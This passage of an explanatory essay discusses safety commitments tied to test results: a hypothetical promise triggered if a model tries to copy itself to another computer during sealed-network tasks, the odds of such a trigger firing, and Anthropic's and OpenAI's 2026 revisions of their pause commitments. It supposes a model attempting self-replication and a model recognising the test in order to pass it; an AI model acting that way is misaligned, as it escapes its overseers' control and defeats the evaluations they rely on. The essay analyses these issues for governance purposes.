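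### A promise tied to a test result

Companies and governments can also decide in advance what they will do if a test comes out badly. Suppose a company makes this promise:

> Before we release a model, an independent laboratory will give it 200 tasks in a sealed network. If the model tries to copy itself to another computer in three or more tasks, we will not train a more capable model until a corrected version makes no such attempt in 200 new tasks.

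People who disagree about the risk can still support this promise to stop if the test gives a bad result. If stopping would cost $10 billion, a sceptic who sees a 1% chance of a bad result expects the promise to cost $100 million. Someone who sees a 50% chance expects it to prevent something dangerous. The test will also check both predictions.

The numbers in the promise affect how likely a model is to trigger the precaution. A model that tries to copy itself in 5% of such tasks would trigger it 99.8% of the time, but one that tries in 1% of them would pass about two times in three, and one that tries in 0.1% would almost always pass. A model that recognises the test could also pass.

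The promise can fail in other ways. If it said "a significant tendency to copy itself" instead of "three or more", the company could dispute whether the result was significant. If the test took four months and the company released a new model every ten weeks, the result would describe a model the company had already replaced. The company could also withdraw the promise when keeping it became expensive.

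### Anthropic's promise to pause

All three problems affected Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company introduced in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model passed certain levels of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's safety work fell behind.

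The policy had some success. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

But the thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic had expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. Passing them didn't show that the risk was high either, because someone can know a lot of biology and still be unable to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such a trial finishes. Anthropic says it introduced the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, but that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade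 other companies and governments to act.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) without the promise to pause. The policy explains that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point about competitors who were "blazing ahead". Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before it had to keep it.

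Many people thought that Anthropic had broken its word. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, are more forgiving. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, since doing so could force it to take very burdensome measures. They were unhappy about the change at first, but decided that it is better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't have kept.

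Anthropic's honesty is an improvement, but outsiders now have less to check. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals. It also says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and unless it names a test result in advance, no result can show that it has broken its policy.

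OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that the company "cannot rule out" that its coming model, Astra, had reached it. OpenAI then paused some of its internal work on the model to put stricter safeguards in place, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). It took this precaution based on what OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* calls preliminary evidence, even though the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required.

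But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. There may be good reasons to revise rules after a serious incident, but a company that sets the threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it and can change the rules at any time is accountable mainly to itself.

A law that applied the same trigger to every company would remove Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise, at least in the countries that passed it. Williams and Freund argue that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, the company should be pushing harder for such rules. The government would then have to explain to the public why the test result that triggers the law is a good sign of danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor would insist. This would be much easier if the trigger were a model's attempt to copy itself than if it were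 a forecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction.
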